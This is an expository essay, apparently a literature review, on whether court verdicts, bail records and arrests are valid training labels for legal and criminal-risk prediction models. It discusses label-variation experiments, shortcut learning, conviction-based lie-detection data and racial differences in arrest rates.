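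Patterson doubts that a proposition of law is true because it matches some independent fact, or merely because people agree on it. He looks instead at how lawyers show that it is true. In his example, the claim is that an ordinance requiring a parade permit for any gathering of twelve or more people is unconstitutional. The ground is the permit requirement, and the warrant, which connects the ground to the claim, is the First Amendment's protection of peaceful assembly. Lawyers then have to justify their use of the warrant, and Patterson recognises six ways to do so: textual, doctrinal, historical, prudential, structural and ethical argument. He holds that no legal argument exists outside these forms, though they developed historically and could change.

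Patterson rejects the view that group agreement makes a statement true. He borrows from the philosopher Hilary Putnam the idea that a true statement is one that a sufficiently well-placed speaker would be fully warranted in making. An official who decided a claim after reading half the file was not well placed, even if the institution later endorsed the decision. Steging and Zbiegień, who bring Patterson into the debate about training labels, therefore slightly overstate his position when they read him as making legal truth a matter of institutional endorsement.

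On this account, a verdict alone is a poor label because it omits what would make it correct. A developer would want the ground, the warrant and the supporting argument for each case, and would count a prediction as a success only if acceptable reasons supported it. The ground can also be false, and then no form of argument can make the claim correct, as when the ordinance never required a permit.

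### Verdicts as statements about the event

Charles Nesson, a Harvard law professor, thought that courts need verdicts the public can accept. In *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985), he argued that people should be able to take a verdict as a statement about what happened, not just about how strong the evidence was. He reasoned that people learn not to kill when they hear that a man is going to prison because he killed a guard, but if they hear that the evidence against him was strong enough, they learn to be careful about evidence instead.

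Nesson used this idea to explain why courts resist purely statistical proof. Harvard Wiki's *Blue Bus* describes a hypothetical in which a blue bus runs someone off the road, and the victim can prove only that the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses on the route. A civil plaintiff normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than false, yet the victim loses under the rule examined in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* (Shaviro, 1989). If 100 such victims sued separately, the defendant's buses would have caused about 80 of the accidents, but the court's records would show that the defendant was not liable for any of them.

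The kind of evidence can affect the training label as much as its strength does. In a 1979 article, excerpted in Harvard Wiki's *Prison Yard (1979)*, Nesson imagined a group of prisoners of whom all but one kill a guard. In Shaviro's version there are 25 prisoners, so each is 96 percent likely to be guilty, but a court would probably not let a jury convict on that figure alone. With only two prisoners the probability would be far lower, but some further circumstantial evidence might be enough to send the case to a jury. Nesson wondered whether "some risks of inaccurate verdicts" are "more acceptable than others".

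Shaviro disagrees, concluding that five moral arguments for treating statistical evidence differently all come down to making the risk of error less obvious, which he calls squeamishness. His criticism applies fairly well to training data, which records a conviction based on doubtful testimony the same way as one based on overwhelming evidence. Even if Nesson is right, public acceptability is a reason for a court to stand by its verdict, but not for a developer to believe the verdict is true.

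Developers also have no easy way to check whether a verdict matches what happened. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, excerpted on the same Harvard page, pointed out that a bet on a horse race makes sense because a photograph at the finish will settle it. Later evidence usually won't settle a bet on a defendant's guilt, because the jurors already have nearly all the evidence anyone is likely to get.

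### When the law takes a verdict back

Risinger cites new DNA evidence that has cleared people convicted of serious crimes, some of them sentenced to death. If verdicts were correct by definition, these people would have become innocent only when a court released them, although nothing about the crime had changed, and no legal system describes an exoneration that way.

The definition does work for the narrow purpose of establishing whether someone has a conviction. If a law bars anyone with a conviction from a certain job, the conviction itself is the true state, and a criminal register is the right place to look it up, although the register should not be used to find out who committed the crime.

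Courts routinely hear appeals because verdicts can be wrong, but the results are not a clean set of corrected labels. A court may overturn a conviction because of a procedural fault without finding that the defendant is innocent. It may also uphold a verdict only because it defers to the jury, which Risinger thinks American courts do too readily when the verdict rests on live testimony. He proposes that judges ask whether a conviction is unsafe, a standard borrowed partly from British law. Verdicts that nobody reopens are no better confirmed, since most of those cases have no DNA to test. The highest court may be wrong too. Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1953 that he and his colleagues were "infallible only because we are final", meaning that no higher court could reverse their decisions.

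A developer who wants to predict "the court's answer" must therefore choose a court. The European Court of Human Rights decides most of its important cases in Chambers of seven judges, and a Grand Chamber of 17 can reach a different result. Steging and Zbiegień treated the Grand Chamber's rulings as correct and trained models to predict violations of the right to a fair trial. They scored the models with a correlation measure on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A model trained on both Grand Chamber rulings and unaltered Chamber rulings scored about 14 on new Chamber cases and −5 on new Grand Chamber cases. The test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases, which tend to be longer and were not chosen at random, so the gap cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

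Split votes raised a further problem, because a prediction could depend on how the researchers handled them. For one Chamber case, with the same facts, the average predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 when they labelled any training case a violation if at least one judge had found one, and 0.02 when they trained only on unanimous Chamber cases.

In bail cases, defendants held in jail nearly always appear in court because they are in custody. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares ways of labelling such defendants in about 90,000 Pennsylvania cases. One method keeps the recorded outcome, "appeared", as if the defendant had come voluntarily. Another changes it to "failed to appear", assuming that the judge who ordered detention was right about the risk. The second method comes close to treating the judge's decision as correct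 by definition, and it could create a feedback loop. The labelling method affected the predictions more than the choice among three types of model did. Defendants would struggle to contest either label, since they cannot prove what they would have done if released.

### The standard of proof inside the label

A verdict can be legally correct and still be a false label. A jury that thinks a defendant is probably guilty, but has a reasonable doubt, must acquit. If the defendant did commit the crime, the jury has followed the law, but the database contains a false negative. Laudan (2010), in *Need verdicts come in pairs?*, argues that an acquittal is consistent with anything from proven innocence to very probable guilt, and so does not exonerate anyone.

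The standard of proof reflects how a society weighs two kinds of mistake. In an example of Shaviro's, convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If *p* is the probability of guilt, convicting then does less expected harm only when 19(1 − *p*) is smaller than *p*, that is, when *p* is above 95 percent. Where both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50 percent. (Courts do not usually put a number on reasonable doubt.)

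An invented set of 1,000 fraud cases shows the effect on labels. The evidence supports a 98 percent probability of fraud in 400 cases, 70 percent in 300 and 20 percent in the other 300. If these probabilities are exactly right, 662 of the accused committed fraud and 338 did not.

| | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of fraud | 700 | 400 |
| Findings that are false | 98 | 8 |
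| Sensitivity | 91% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 29% | 2% |
| Actual fraud among people cleared | 20% | 45% |

The people, their conduct and the evidence are identical in both columns, and nobody has misjudged anything. A developer who pooled criminal verdicts with administrative findings, which often need less proof, would mix the two columns. If one group of people was more often prosecuted and another more often given an administrative penalty, a model could learn a difference in fraud between the groups that came entirely from the standard of proof.

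A third verdict would preserve some of the information that is lost with only two. For centuries juries in Scotland could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven", although nobody settled exactly what "not proven" meant. Whiteley finds eight plausible meanings and proposes that jurors return "not guilty" only if they believe the accused did not commit the crime, and "not proven" when they have no belief either way. With two verdicts, both kinds of defendant are labelled as negatives in the data.

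Benefit decisions often have the reverse problem, because the claimant may have to prove entitlement. An office that denies a disability claim for lack of medical records has found only that the claimant did not prove the case. If a developer labels such claimants "not disabled", the model will learn to treat missing medical records as evidence that a person is not disabled.

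## Experiments with court decisions and altered labels

Researchers can test how much labels matter by training the same kind of model on the same cases several times, with different answers attached each time. A few have done this with court rulings, bail files and simple rules of conduct. Far more studies treat the court's answer as correct and try to predict it. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues report that such studies are typically about 80 percent accurate, and mention the hope that these systems will eventually reduce human error among judges. But measuring how often a system agrees with judges can't show that it corrects their errors. Many of these studies also don't involve actual forecasting.

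### Judgments that give away the result

To forecast the outcome of a case, a model needs documents that existed before the decision, such as the claim form and the other side's response. Researchers can rarely get these, so they usually train on the published judgment with the outcome removed. But the judge wrote that text after reaching a decision, partly to justify it, so even the description of the facts may hint at who won.

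Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much models benefit from such hints. They used 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as unfair dismissal and discrimination. Language models first summarised the facts of each judgment, with instructions to leave out the outcome, and described each claim in a few words, such as "discrimination due to age". Other models then predicted whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result, such as an order to submit more evidence.

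The researchers scored predictions by macro-F1, out of 100. Each possible outcome gets a score that combines the share of predictions of that outcome that were correct with the share of actual cases of it that the model found. These scores are then averaged, so a model can't do well by always guessing the most common outcome. The best model scored about 62, and two legal experts given the same summaries scored about 51.

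Human readers found language that hinted at the result in 289 of the 1,128 test claims. All but one of the standard models did better on those claims than on the rest. The best model relied on 5,000 three-word phrases, so the researchers could remove suspicious ones and measure the effect. To find them, they used DeepSeek, a language model, which picked out 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to".

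| Phrases available to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 giveaway phrases | 56.1 |
| All 5,000 in training, giveaways hidden in the test | 60.9 |
| Giveaways removed before training | 61.6 |

A model using only the giveaway phrases beat the experts, yet removing those phrases before training lowered the score by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments are still usable for training if developers check them for leaks. That seems reasonable, but the loss may also be small because the other 4,800 phrases contain hints too. The list of 200 giveaways was rough. A law professor and a doctoral candidate who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with each other on 73 percent of them, and DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53 percent. One of the supposed giveaways, "unauthorised deduction from", is also part of the usual name for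 a kind of wage claim, which a claimant would know from the start.

Medvedeva and colleagues used documents written before the judgments, so they didn't have to guess which phrases leak the outcome. The European Court of Human Rights sends some applications to the government concerned, often years before it decides the case, with a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them and a list of questions. The researchers trained three kinds of model on these documents and, separately, on the facts sections of the eventual judgments in the same cases. The task was to classify each case by whether the court had found any violation of the European Convention on Human Rights.

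For cases decided in 2019, the models' macro-F1 scores were between 79 and 92 with the judgments and between 60 and 65 with the earlier documents. Cases from 2016, 2017 and 2018 showed a similar drop. Cases from 2020 did not, because scores with the judgments were also low, at roughly the level of those with the earlier documents. The researchers looked for a reason and found none.

Trimming the judgments, which were slightly longer, to the length of the earlier documents made little difference to the one model tested this way. A harder problem is that the earlier documents give only the applicant's side, while a judgment also draws on the government's reply and the court's own investigation, so some of the drop must come from missing information. Still, it is telling that the two more advanced models beat the simplest one by up to 13 points on the 2019 judgments, which were written once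 the court knew the answer, but had no advantage on the earlier documents.

### Agreement with the court

These scores all measure agreement with a court. Watson and colleagues refer to their test labels as "ground truth", but the experts who produced them had only read each judgment to find out what the tribunal decided. If the tribunal wrongly rejected an honest employee's claim, a model that predicts a win scores lower. The two legal experts who scored 51 may have been right about some of the claims on which they disagreed with the tribunal, but the data can't show whether they were.

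The text of a decision has the same slant as its label. If the tribunal disbelieved the employee, the summary of the facts probably follows the employer's version. If that was a mistake, a lawyer who applied the law perfectly to the summary would reach the same wrong answer. Deleting phrases such as "claimant failed to" doesn't help, because the mistake is in the account of what happened.

Using only documents from before the decision makes a forecast fairer, though it still predicts what the court will decide. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, studied 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 American states. At each new filing, their model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was already on file. It was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for always guessing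 "settlement", the most common result in the test cases. The most useful information was how often plaintiffs had won similar cases in the past.

For about one document in twenty, the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 percent, and those forecasts were right 95 to 97 percent of the time. They are valuable to a litigant deciding whether to settle, but they are much weaker evidence of who deserved to win. Lera and colleagues note that state courts handle many small, routine claims, often brought by companies against people without lawyers, and that easily predicted cases tend to end early, some by default. A defendant who never replies to a debt claim will usually lose, so a model can predict that result with near certainty even if nobody has checked whether the money was owed.

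Some cases stayed unpredictable even when the researchers added information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers. This information improved accuracy by up to nine percentage points in the easier cases but not at all in the hardest. The data can't show whether the hardest cases lack a determinate legal answer, as one side of the debate over right answers would expect, or whether the decisive facts were missing from the files.

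A label can also depend on which judge heard the case. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, studied 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors that judges may consider but doesn't rank them. Zambrano trained some models on the rulings of a single judge and others on the combined rulings of many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85, compared with 82.63 for the general model, which had learned from 20 to 100 times as many rulings. What a model learned about one judge did not carry over to others.

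Part of that gap may come from comparing the best of many single-judge models with one general model, which favours the former. A judge who nearly always decides the same way is also easy to predict. Judges in different places may also see different families. Shared residence made up almost 20 percent of the rulings in the court at Pau and about 5 percent at Montpellier, but parents in the two areas may have wanted different things. If even some of the gap comes from differences between the judges, though, a child's file could have received a different label in another courtroom, and the general model learns a blend of the judges' habits.

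### Convictions as evidence of lying

Some researchers have used verdicts to label something that no court decided. Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues wanted to train a lie detector on people with a real reason to lie, because volunteers who lie in a laboratory have little at stake. Their 2015 paper, *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data*, introduced a set of 121 video clips, mostly from American trials, with an average length of 28 seconds. They labelled 61 clips deceptive and 60 truthful.

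Many of the labels came from trial outcomes. If the court found a defendant guilty, clips of that defendant could count as deceptive and clips of witnesses in the same trial as truthful. Testimony in favour of a guilty suspect counted as deceptive. An acquittal or exoneration was grounds for the label "truthful". The clips of exonerated people came from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free the wrongly convicted. Statements that police investigators had verified also counted as truthful, so the same suspect could appear in both truthful and deceptive clips.

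The labels therefore have better support than verdicts alone would give them, but the convictions are a weak point. A guilty verdict means the jury thought the prosecution had proved the crime, not that everything the defendant said in a particular half-minute was false. If the jury convicted an innocent person, an honest denial went into the data as a lie, though the same denial would have counted as truthful if that person had later been exonerated. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues cite 873 American exonerations between 1989 and 2012 as a reason courts need better ways to detect deception, but those cases are also a reason to doubt labels based on convictions.

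The best-known result is an accuracy of 60 to 75 percent, compared with 54 to 60 percent for three people who watched the same clips with sound. The 75 percent came from an algorithm that combined the speakers' words with their gestures and facial expressions. A second algorithm with the same information got 50.4 percent, the same score as calling every clip deceptive. With so few clips, the choice of algorithm could determine whether the method appeared to work.

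A model could reach 75 percent in other ways without detecting lies. The clips showed only 56 speakers, and the researchers tested each clip with a model trained on the other 120, which could include clips of the same person. The two labels also tended to go with different roles. A defendant denying murder and a witness describing a burglary will differ in manner and vocabulary even if both are honest. A stronger test would compare true and false denials by people in the same position, using evidence independent of the verdict to establish which were true.

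The research group and others continued to use courtroom clips. In *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*, Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues describe models that could assist decisions at trial as an important line of research. If a court used a detector trained on convictions, the score would partly measure how much a witness resembles people whom earlier juries disbelieved, but it would be presented to the court as a measure of honesty.

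### Nine treatments of the same rulings

Unlike the other studies described so far, Steging and Zbiegień's work on the European Court of Human Rights varied the labels. They treated the Grand Chamber's rulings as correct and the Chambers' rulings as uncertain. They had 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases, and used those decided before 2015 for training and later ones for testing. In every version of the experiment, the same type of language model read the facts section of the judgment and predicted whether the court had found a violation.

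The researchers tried nine ways of handling the Chamber cases in training. Three leave out some or all of the Chamber cases, and the others keep them and either change or preserve their labels. The scores use the same correlation measure as before, where 100 is perfect, and each is an average over seven training runs.

| Treatment of Chamber cases in training | Score on 871 Chamber cases | Score on 34 Grand Chamber cases |
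|---|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's ruling | 14 | −5 |
| Leave them all out | 0 | 19 |
| Leave them out, and give more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | 1 | 23 |
| Copy the ruling in the most similar Grand Chamber case | 9 | 5 |
| Use each judge's vote as a separate label | 16 | −6 |
| Use the share of judges who voted for a violation | 14 | 2 |
| "Violation" if any judge voted for one | 12 | 1 |
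| "No violation" if any judge voted against one | 14 | 4 |
| Keep only unanimous rulings | 15 | 1 |

This is what we would expect if each model learned to agree with the body that supplied its labels. Models trained on Chamber rulings had some success with new Chamber cases but almost none with Grand Chamber cases, and the reverse was true of models trained only on Grand Chamber rulings. A developer who tested only on Chamber cases would choose the fifth treatment, which did worst on Grand Chamber cases.

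The Grand Chamber column is very weak evidence, however. With 34 cases divided almost evenly between violations and non-violations, one extra correct answer raises the score by about 6 points, so the best and worst treatments are only about five cases apart. Scores for most treatments also varied a good deal between the seven runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for the top one. The models trained only on Grand Chamber rulings differed from the others in more than their labels, because they had 116 cases to learn from, against 1,376 Chamber cases for the others. Steging and Zbiegień present the experiment as an illustration and don't recommend any of the nine treatments.

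The differences between the models' predictions are a firmer finding, because comparing two models' answers requires no correct label. Counting a violation whenever one judge had voted for it pushed most predictions close to 1, while copying labels from similar Grand Chamber cases kept them much lower. Besides the Chamber case mentioned earlier, a second case produced an equally large gap, of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, this time between keeping only unanimous rulings and using only Grand Chamber cases with the extra weighting. The researchers read both cases and found nothing unusual to explain the gaps.

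### Five treatments of jailed defendants

Their bail study used far more data, with 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from January 2016 to June 2020. The models predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, which happened in about 3.8 percent of cases.

Steging and Zbiegień first had to decide which defendants had unknown outcomes because jail had ensured that they came to court. They included people who were refused bail and people who had not paid their bail in full, because most of that second group stayed in jail too. They usually also included people whose bond had ended for another reason, such as a transfer. They counted outcomes as known for defendants who had paid bail or met other conditions of release, and for those who had lost their bail by not turning up.

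They then prepared five versions of the training data. The first kept the recorded label "appeared" for jailed defendants, and the second changed it to "failed to appear". The third left these defendants out, and the fourth did the same but gave extra weight to released defendants who resembled them. The fifth gave each jailed defendant a label based on the 52 most similar people with known outcomes.

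The second version is meant to treat the judge's detention order as correct, but in many of these cases the judge had been willing to release the defendant on bail. Someone who couldn't raise the money is then labeled as a person who would have fled. Judges may also detain people who seem dangerous, regardless of whether they would come to court. A model trained on these labels could learn to treat signs of poverty or perceived danger as signs of flight risk.

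The researchers trained three common types of model on each of the five versions and tested them on defendants with known outcomes. All fifteen combinations scored similarly, between about 10 and 11.5 on the same correlation measure, partly because the test left out the people whose labels had changed. The predicted risks did depend heavily on the labels, and two defendants whom the researchers examined individually got quite different risks from different versions. A developer who looked only at the scores might reasonably miss this and conclude that the labels hardly mattered.

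The two versions without jailed defendants gave nearly identical predictions, so the extra weighting made very little difference. This doesn't prove that leaving people out is harmless, because weighting can't correct for what judges see outside the file or for kinds of defendants they never release.

Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the first two versions as lower and upper limits on a defendant's predicted risk. One assumes that every jailed defendant would have come to court, and the other that none would. If the two predictions are similar, the unknown outcomes matter little for that defendant. If one is low and the other high, the records can't support a confident score, however well the model does on people who were released. This comparison doesn't show whether such models do better than judges when tested against later outcomes.

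### Labelling the facts or judging the rule

If verdicts are unreliable, people could instead label only the facts, and a computer could apply the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method gives the same answers as asking people directly whether someone broke the rule.

They wrote four short codes modelled on real ones: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code listed three features, and anything with at least one of them broke the rule. A dog was unsuitable for the building if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. A meal was unacceptable if it had a lot of sugar, a significant amount of fried food or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.

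For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 items, which were photographs in three cases and written comments in the fourth. Twenty people labelled every item under each set of instructions:

- In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present. They didn't see the code. The researchers then recorded a violation if a person had said yes to any feature.
- In the rule condition, people read the code and said whether the item broke it. They then marked the features that justified their answer.

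Altogether, 3,373 people from the United States and Canada took part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers blocked anyone who had worked on a code under one set of instructions from working on it under another.

People in the factual condition found more violations under all four codes than people in the other condition, which suggests that judging whether a rule was broken involves more than finding facts and applying logic. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. For individual items, the difference was statistically significant in 3.5 percent of comments and 37.8 percent of meals, rising to 63 percent among meals whose features people disagreed about.

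Part of this could be arithmetic. Someone who wrongly says yes to each feature 5 percent of the time, independently, will wrongly flag about 14 percent of harmless items, because there are three chances to make a mistake. But arithmetic can't explain all of it, because people in the rule condition were also less likely to mark individual features as present, for 11 of the 12 features across the four codes.

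Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the labels differed because people in the rule condition knew more about the situation, which might make a bare shoulder seem more revealing in an office than at a party. A third group answered the factual questions after learning the purpose, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, and their labels still differed from those in the rule condition. The results also did not change significantly when people judged the rule before the features rather than after, or when the question was about complying with the code rather than breaking it. Prejudice seems an unlikely cause, because two of the largest differences concerned food and dogs.

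A plausible explanation, in their view, is that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is at worst inaccurate, but saying that it breaks the rules could lead to somebody losing their home. People may therefore want to be surer before they find a violation, much as a criminal court requires more proof than a civil one. The experiment didn't measure this directly.

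The researchers then trained models on both kinds of label and tested them on new items, treating the answers from the rule condition as correct. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate under all four codes, although the difference was less certain for comments, and they wrongly reported violations more often. The average loss of accuracy matched the loss from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For comments, switching to a larger model raised accuracy by about 2 percent, while training the smaller model on direct judgments raised it by about 5.5 percent.

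This is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid biased verdicts by training on "just the facts". Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases a year and the gap is 15 percentage points, roughly the wider of these differences. A system trained on factual labels would then find about 1,500 more violations a year than people applying the same rule, even though conduct had not changed. It would look more objective than the officials it replaced, but its extra severity would come from how the developers had worded a question to the people labelling the data.

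The test does not prove that the more lenient answers were right, because the researchers scored the models against direct judgments, which gave an advantage to the models trained on them. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to establish the facts first and then apply logic, or to judge first and then give reasons. For a fixed rule, such as an income limit, establishing the facts first seems clearly right. If officials approve people who earn slightly too much, the labels are wrong, and accurate earnings would be a better target. The case for direct judgment is stronger where the rule itself requires a judgment, as with reasonable force.

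The features in the experiment, such as "large dog" and "high sugar content", were also vaguer than many facts that matter in court, such as who fired a shot. People can look at the same photograph and disagree about whether a dog is large. The participants also had no conflicting witnesses to assess and no responsibility for the outcome, so the gap may be much larger or smaller among judges or benefit officers.

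The results do not favour going back to old verdicts either. Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to collect new judgments for the purpose, under conditions designed to limit bias, and to disclose exactly what they asked the labellers. At a minimum, they want developers to disclose whether a model learned from factual labels and what kind of test set they used, and to warn that a model trained on factual labels may do worse at judging violations. The simplest step they suggest for users is to test the model on direct judgments from the setting where it will be used. Collecting new judgments costs more than downloading past decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues paid about $24,000 for the labels in all four experiments, and those labels came from people glancing at photographs and short comments, not from trained officials reading whole case files.

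## Official crime records compared with independent evidence of offending

Some evidence about crime doesn't depend on an arrest or a verdict. Victims tell survey interviewers about assaults that the police never solved, people admit to drug use that no officer saw, and DNA tests can clear people years after a jury convicted them. Researchers can compare this evidence with official records to estimate how often the records are wrong. Most of these comparisons describe groups, so they suggest how many training labels are wrong but not which ones.

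### Arrest as the measure of reoffending

Tools that predict recidivism, meaning a return to crime after an earlier arrest or conviction, are usually outcome models. According to Northpointe's *FAQ Document*, the company developed the general recidivism scale of COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica criticised, using a sample of people whom officials assessed before sentencing or at the start of probation. The outcome was any arrest in the next two years, so an arrest for shoplifting counted the same as one for armed robbery.

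Outside evaluators used similar outcomes. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2021) tests the tool in Broward County, Florida, against rearrest for any offence and for violent crime. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reports that in ProPublica's test, which covered two years, the tool's predictions were correct 61 percent of the time for any recidivism and 20 percent of the time for violent recidivism. The developer and its best-known critic disagreed about whether COMPAS was fair, but both relied on official records to determine who had reoffended.

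Official records miss most crime. According to a national survey cited in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, the police heard about only two in five violent victimisations in 2019. FBI figures cited in Sandra Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) show that police cleared 45.6 percent of known violent offences and 17.6 percent of known property offences by arrest in 2017. Multiplying the two figures for violence suggests that fewer than one violent crime in five leads to an arrest, though the figures come from different years and cover somewhat different offences.

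A recidivism label, however, describes a person, and a single arrest makes it positive. If each crime carries an independent 10 percent chance of arrest, someone who commits one crime has a 10 percent chance of a positive label, and someone who commits 20 has an 88 percent chance. The labels therefore identify frequent offenders better than one would expect from the low arrest rates. But criminologists have found a small group of people who commit more than 100 crimes a year and have a low chance of arrest for each. If that chance is 2 percent, someone who commits 20 crimes has only a 33 percent chance of a positive label.

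Some innocent people have arrest records, because American police need only probable cause to make an arrest, which is far less proof than a court needs to convict. Some tools, such as Britain's Offender Group Reconviction Scale, predict a new conviction rather than a new arrest. This avoids counting people as reoffenders when the police arrested them but the courts cleared them. However, it also misses offenders whom prosecutors never charged or couldn't prove guilty.

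### Arrests for violence in sixteen states

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* examines whether police arrest black and white people at the same rate for the same violent crimes. It uses data from the National Incident-Based Reporting System, through which police agencies report details of known crimes to the FBI. The records describe the offender even if nobody was arrested, so researchers can calculate what share of recorded offences led to an arrest.

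The researchers used 2007 to 2016 records from 16 states that reported all their crime data this way. They kept almost 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as black or white.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
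| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |

For every offence in the table, white offenders were more likely than black offenders to be arrested, with large gaps for assault and robbery. Black people can still have a higher arrest rate per head of population, because that rate also depends on how often people offend. The table shows only how often offenders were arrested, and only for crimes known to the police. Mayson calculates that in 2017 the arrest rate per head for murder and robbery was about seven times as high for black people as for white people.

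Most of the gap between arrest rates for black and white offenders comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were black. Each city arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of the state's simple assaults by black offenders and 5 percent of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan. South Carolina was an exception, with large gaps both in its main cities and in the areas around them.

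The researchers offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many black offenders. Police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are black, as they usually are when the offender is black. Or people who have experienced heavy policing and police misconduct may be less willing to help detectives. The data contain little evidence about cooperation. The share of cases that police closed because the victim would not cooperate did not differ by race, but this measure captures only the most explicit refusals.

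Part of the pattern could also come from record-keeping. If some agencies don't report incidents that end without an arrest, their arrest rates will look too high. Arrest rates for simple assault ranged from under 35 percent in Arkansas to 82 percent in Vermont. Some of that variation could come from laws in some places that require an arrest after domestic violence.

The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression, a statistical model that holds other recorded features constant, such as weapons, injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. In this model, white offenders had slightly higher odds of arrest for assault and about 27 percent higher odds for robbery. When the researchers repeated the analysis on different parts of the data, the association between being white and being arrested was typically positive when the victim was white, but weaker or negative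 when the victim was black. They concluded that no single number describes the effect of race and that their model can't support claims about cause.

An earlier study of the same database, by Lantz and Wenger, gives another reason for caution. It also found that, across all incidents, arrest was less likely when the offender was black. But when black and white people committed a crime together, the black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Since partners in a crime share a victim, place and police force, this comparison removes many differences that a regression can miss. However, it covers an unusual set of crimes and can't show how police treat people who offend alone.

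These differences would carry over into a risk tool. Someone who commits a new assault in Nashville is about twice as likely to be labeled a reoffender as someone who does the same in Memphis. A tool trained on both cities would underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis. A developer who assumed that arrests always exaggerate black offending, and lowered black defendants' scores to compensate, could make this error worse. Because few recorded rapes lead to an arrest, a tool could also rate a likely rapist as safer than someone equally likely to commit an aggravated assault.

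### The case for using violent arrests

Many researchers accept that drug arrests are a poor measure of offending but defend the use of arrests for violence. Mayson reports that Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp consider a violent arrest a "valid criterion", free of racial skew in law enforcement. Their study, *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, examines how race and scores on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment relate to future arrest. Its conclusions about bias depend partly on whether arrest is a fair outcome to test against.

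Three main arguments support this view. First, the racial make-up of violent offenders in victim surveys roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. This is good evidence because victims describe their attackers to an interviewer whether or not the police made an arrest. Second, police incident files, including those from the 16 states, don't show black violent offenders facing a higher overall risk of arrest. Third, officers have less freedom to ignore a serious assault than marijuana possession.

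The first two arguments seem to conflict, since a lower arrest rate for black offenders should make them underrepresented among arrestees. Differences in reporting may explain part of the conflict. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* cites evidence that crimes against black victims are generally more likely to reach the police. Suppose police hear about 50 percent of the assaults in one group and make an arrest in 40 percent of those, while in another group they hear about 40 percent and make an arrest in 50 percent of those. In both groups, 20 percent of all assaults lead to an arrest, so arrestees would have the same racial make-up as offenders even though police records would show different arrest rates for reported assaults.

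Violent arrests may therefore be a reasonable way to compare large racial groups across a whole country, but a risk tool has the harder task of ranking individuals. Even if the national averages are equal, two equally dangerous people can have very different chances of a positive label, a problem that none of the three arguments addresses. This can happen because one of them lives in Memphis or tends to commit a type of crime that police rarely solve.

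The case is much weaker for tools that predict any arrest. Mayson notes that black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested black people for it much more often. She also cites research on young people in three cities that found substantial racial differences in police contact, even after accounting for the offences they admitted to. Restricting the prediction to violence avoids much of this distortion, but it leaves fewer positive cases to learn from, and the criminal history that most tools use as input may still include drug arrests.

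### Matching people on crimes instead of arrests

The choice of measure also affects tests of fairness. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) review research on racial differences in how well arrests measure crime. They observe that most tests for bias in risk tools effectively treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending, despite long-standing doubts about it. They also find that few researchers have tried to measure how much of the tools' bias comes from biased arrest records.

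*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) used arrest records from Harris County, Texas, to calculate the scores that four existing tools would give 10,000 people. It first compared black and white people of the same sex and age group with similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. Black people scored higher on every tool, but by less than 3 percent of the tool's range.

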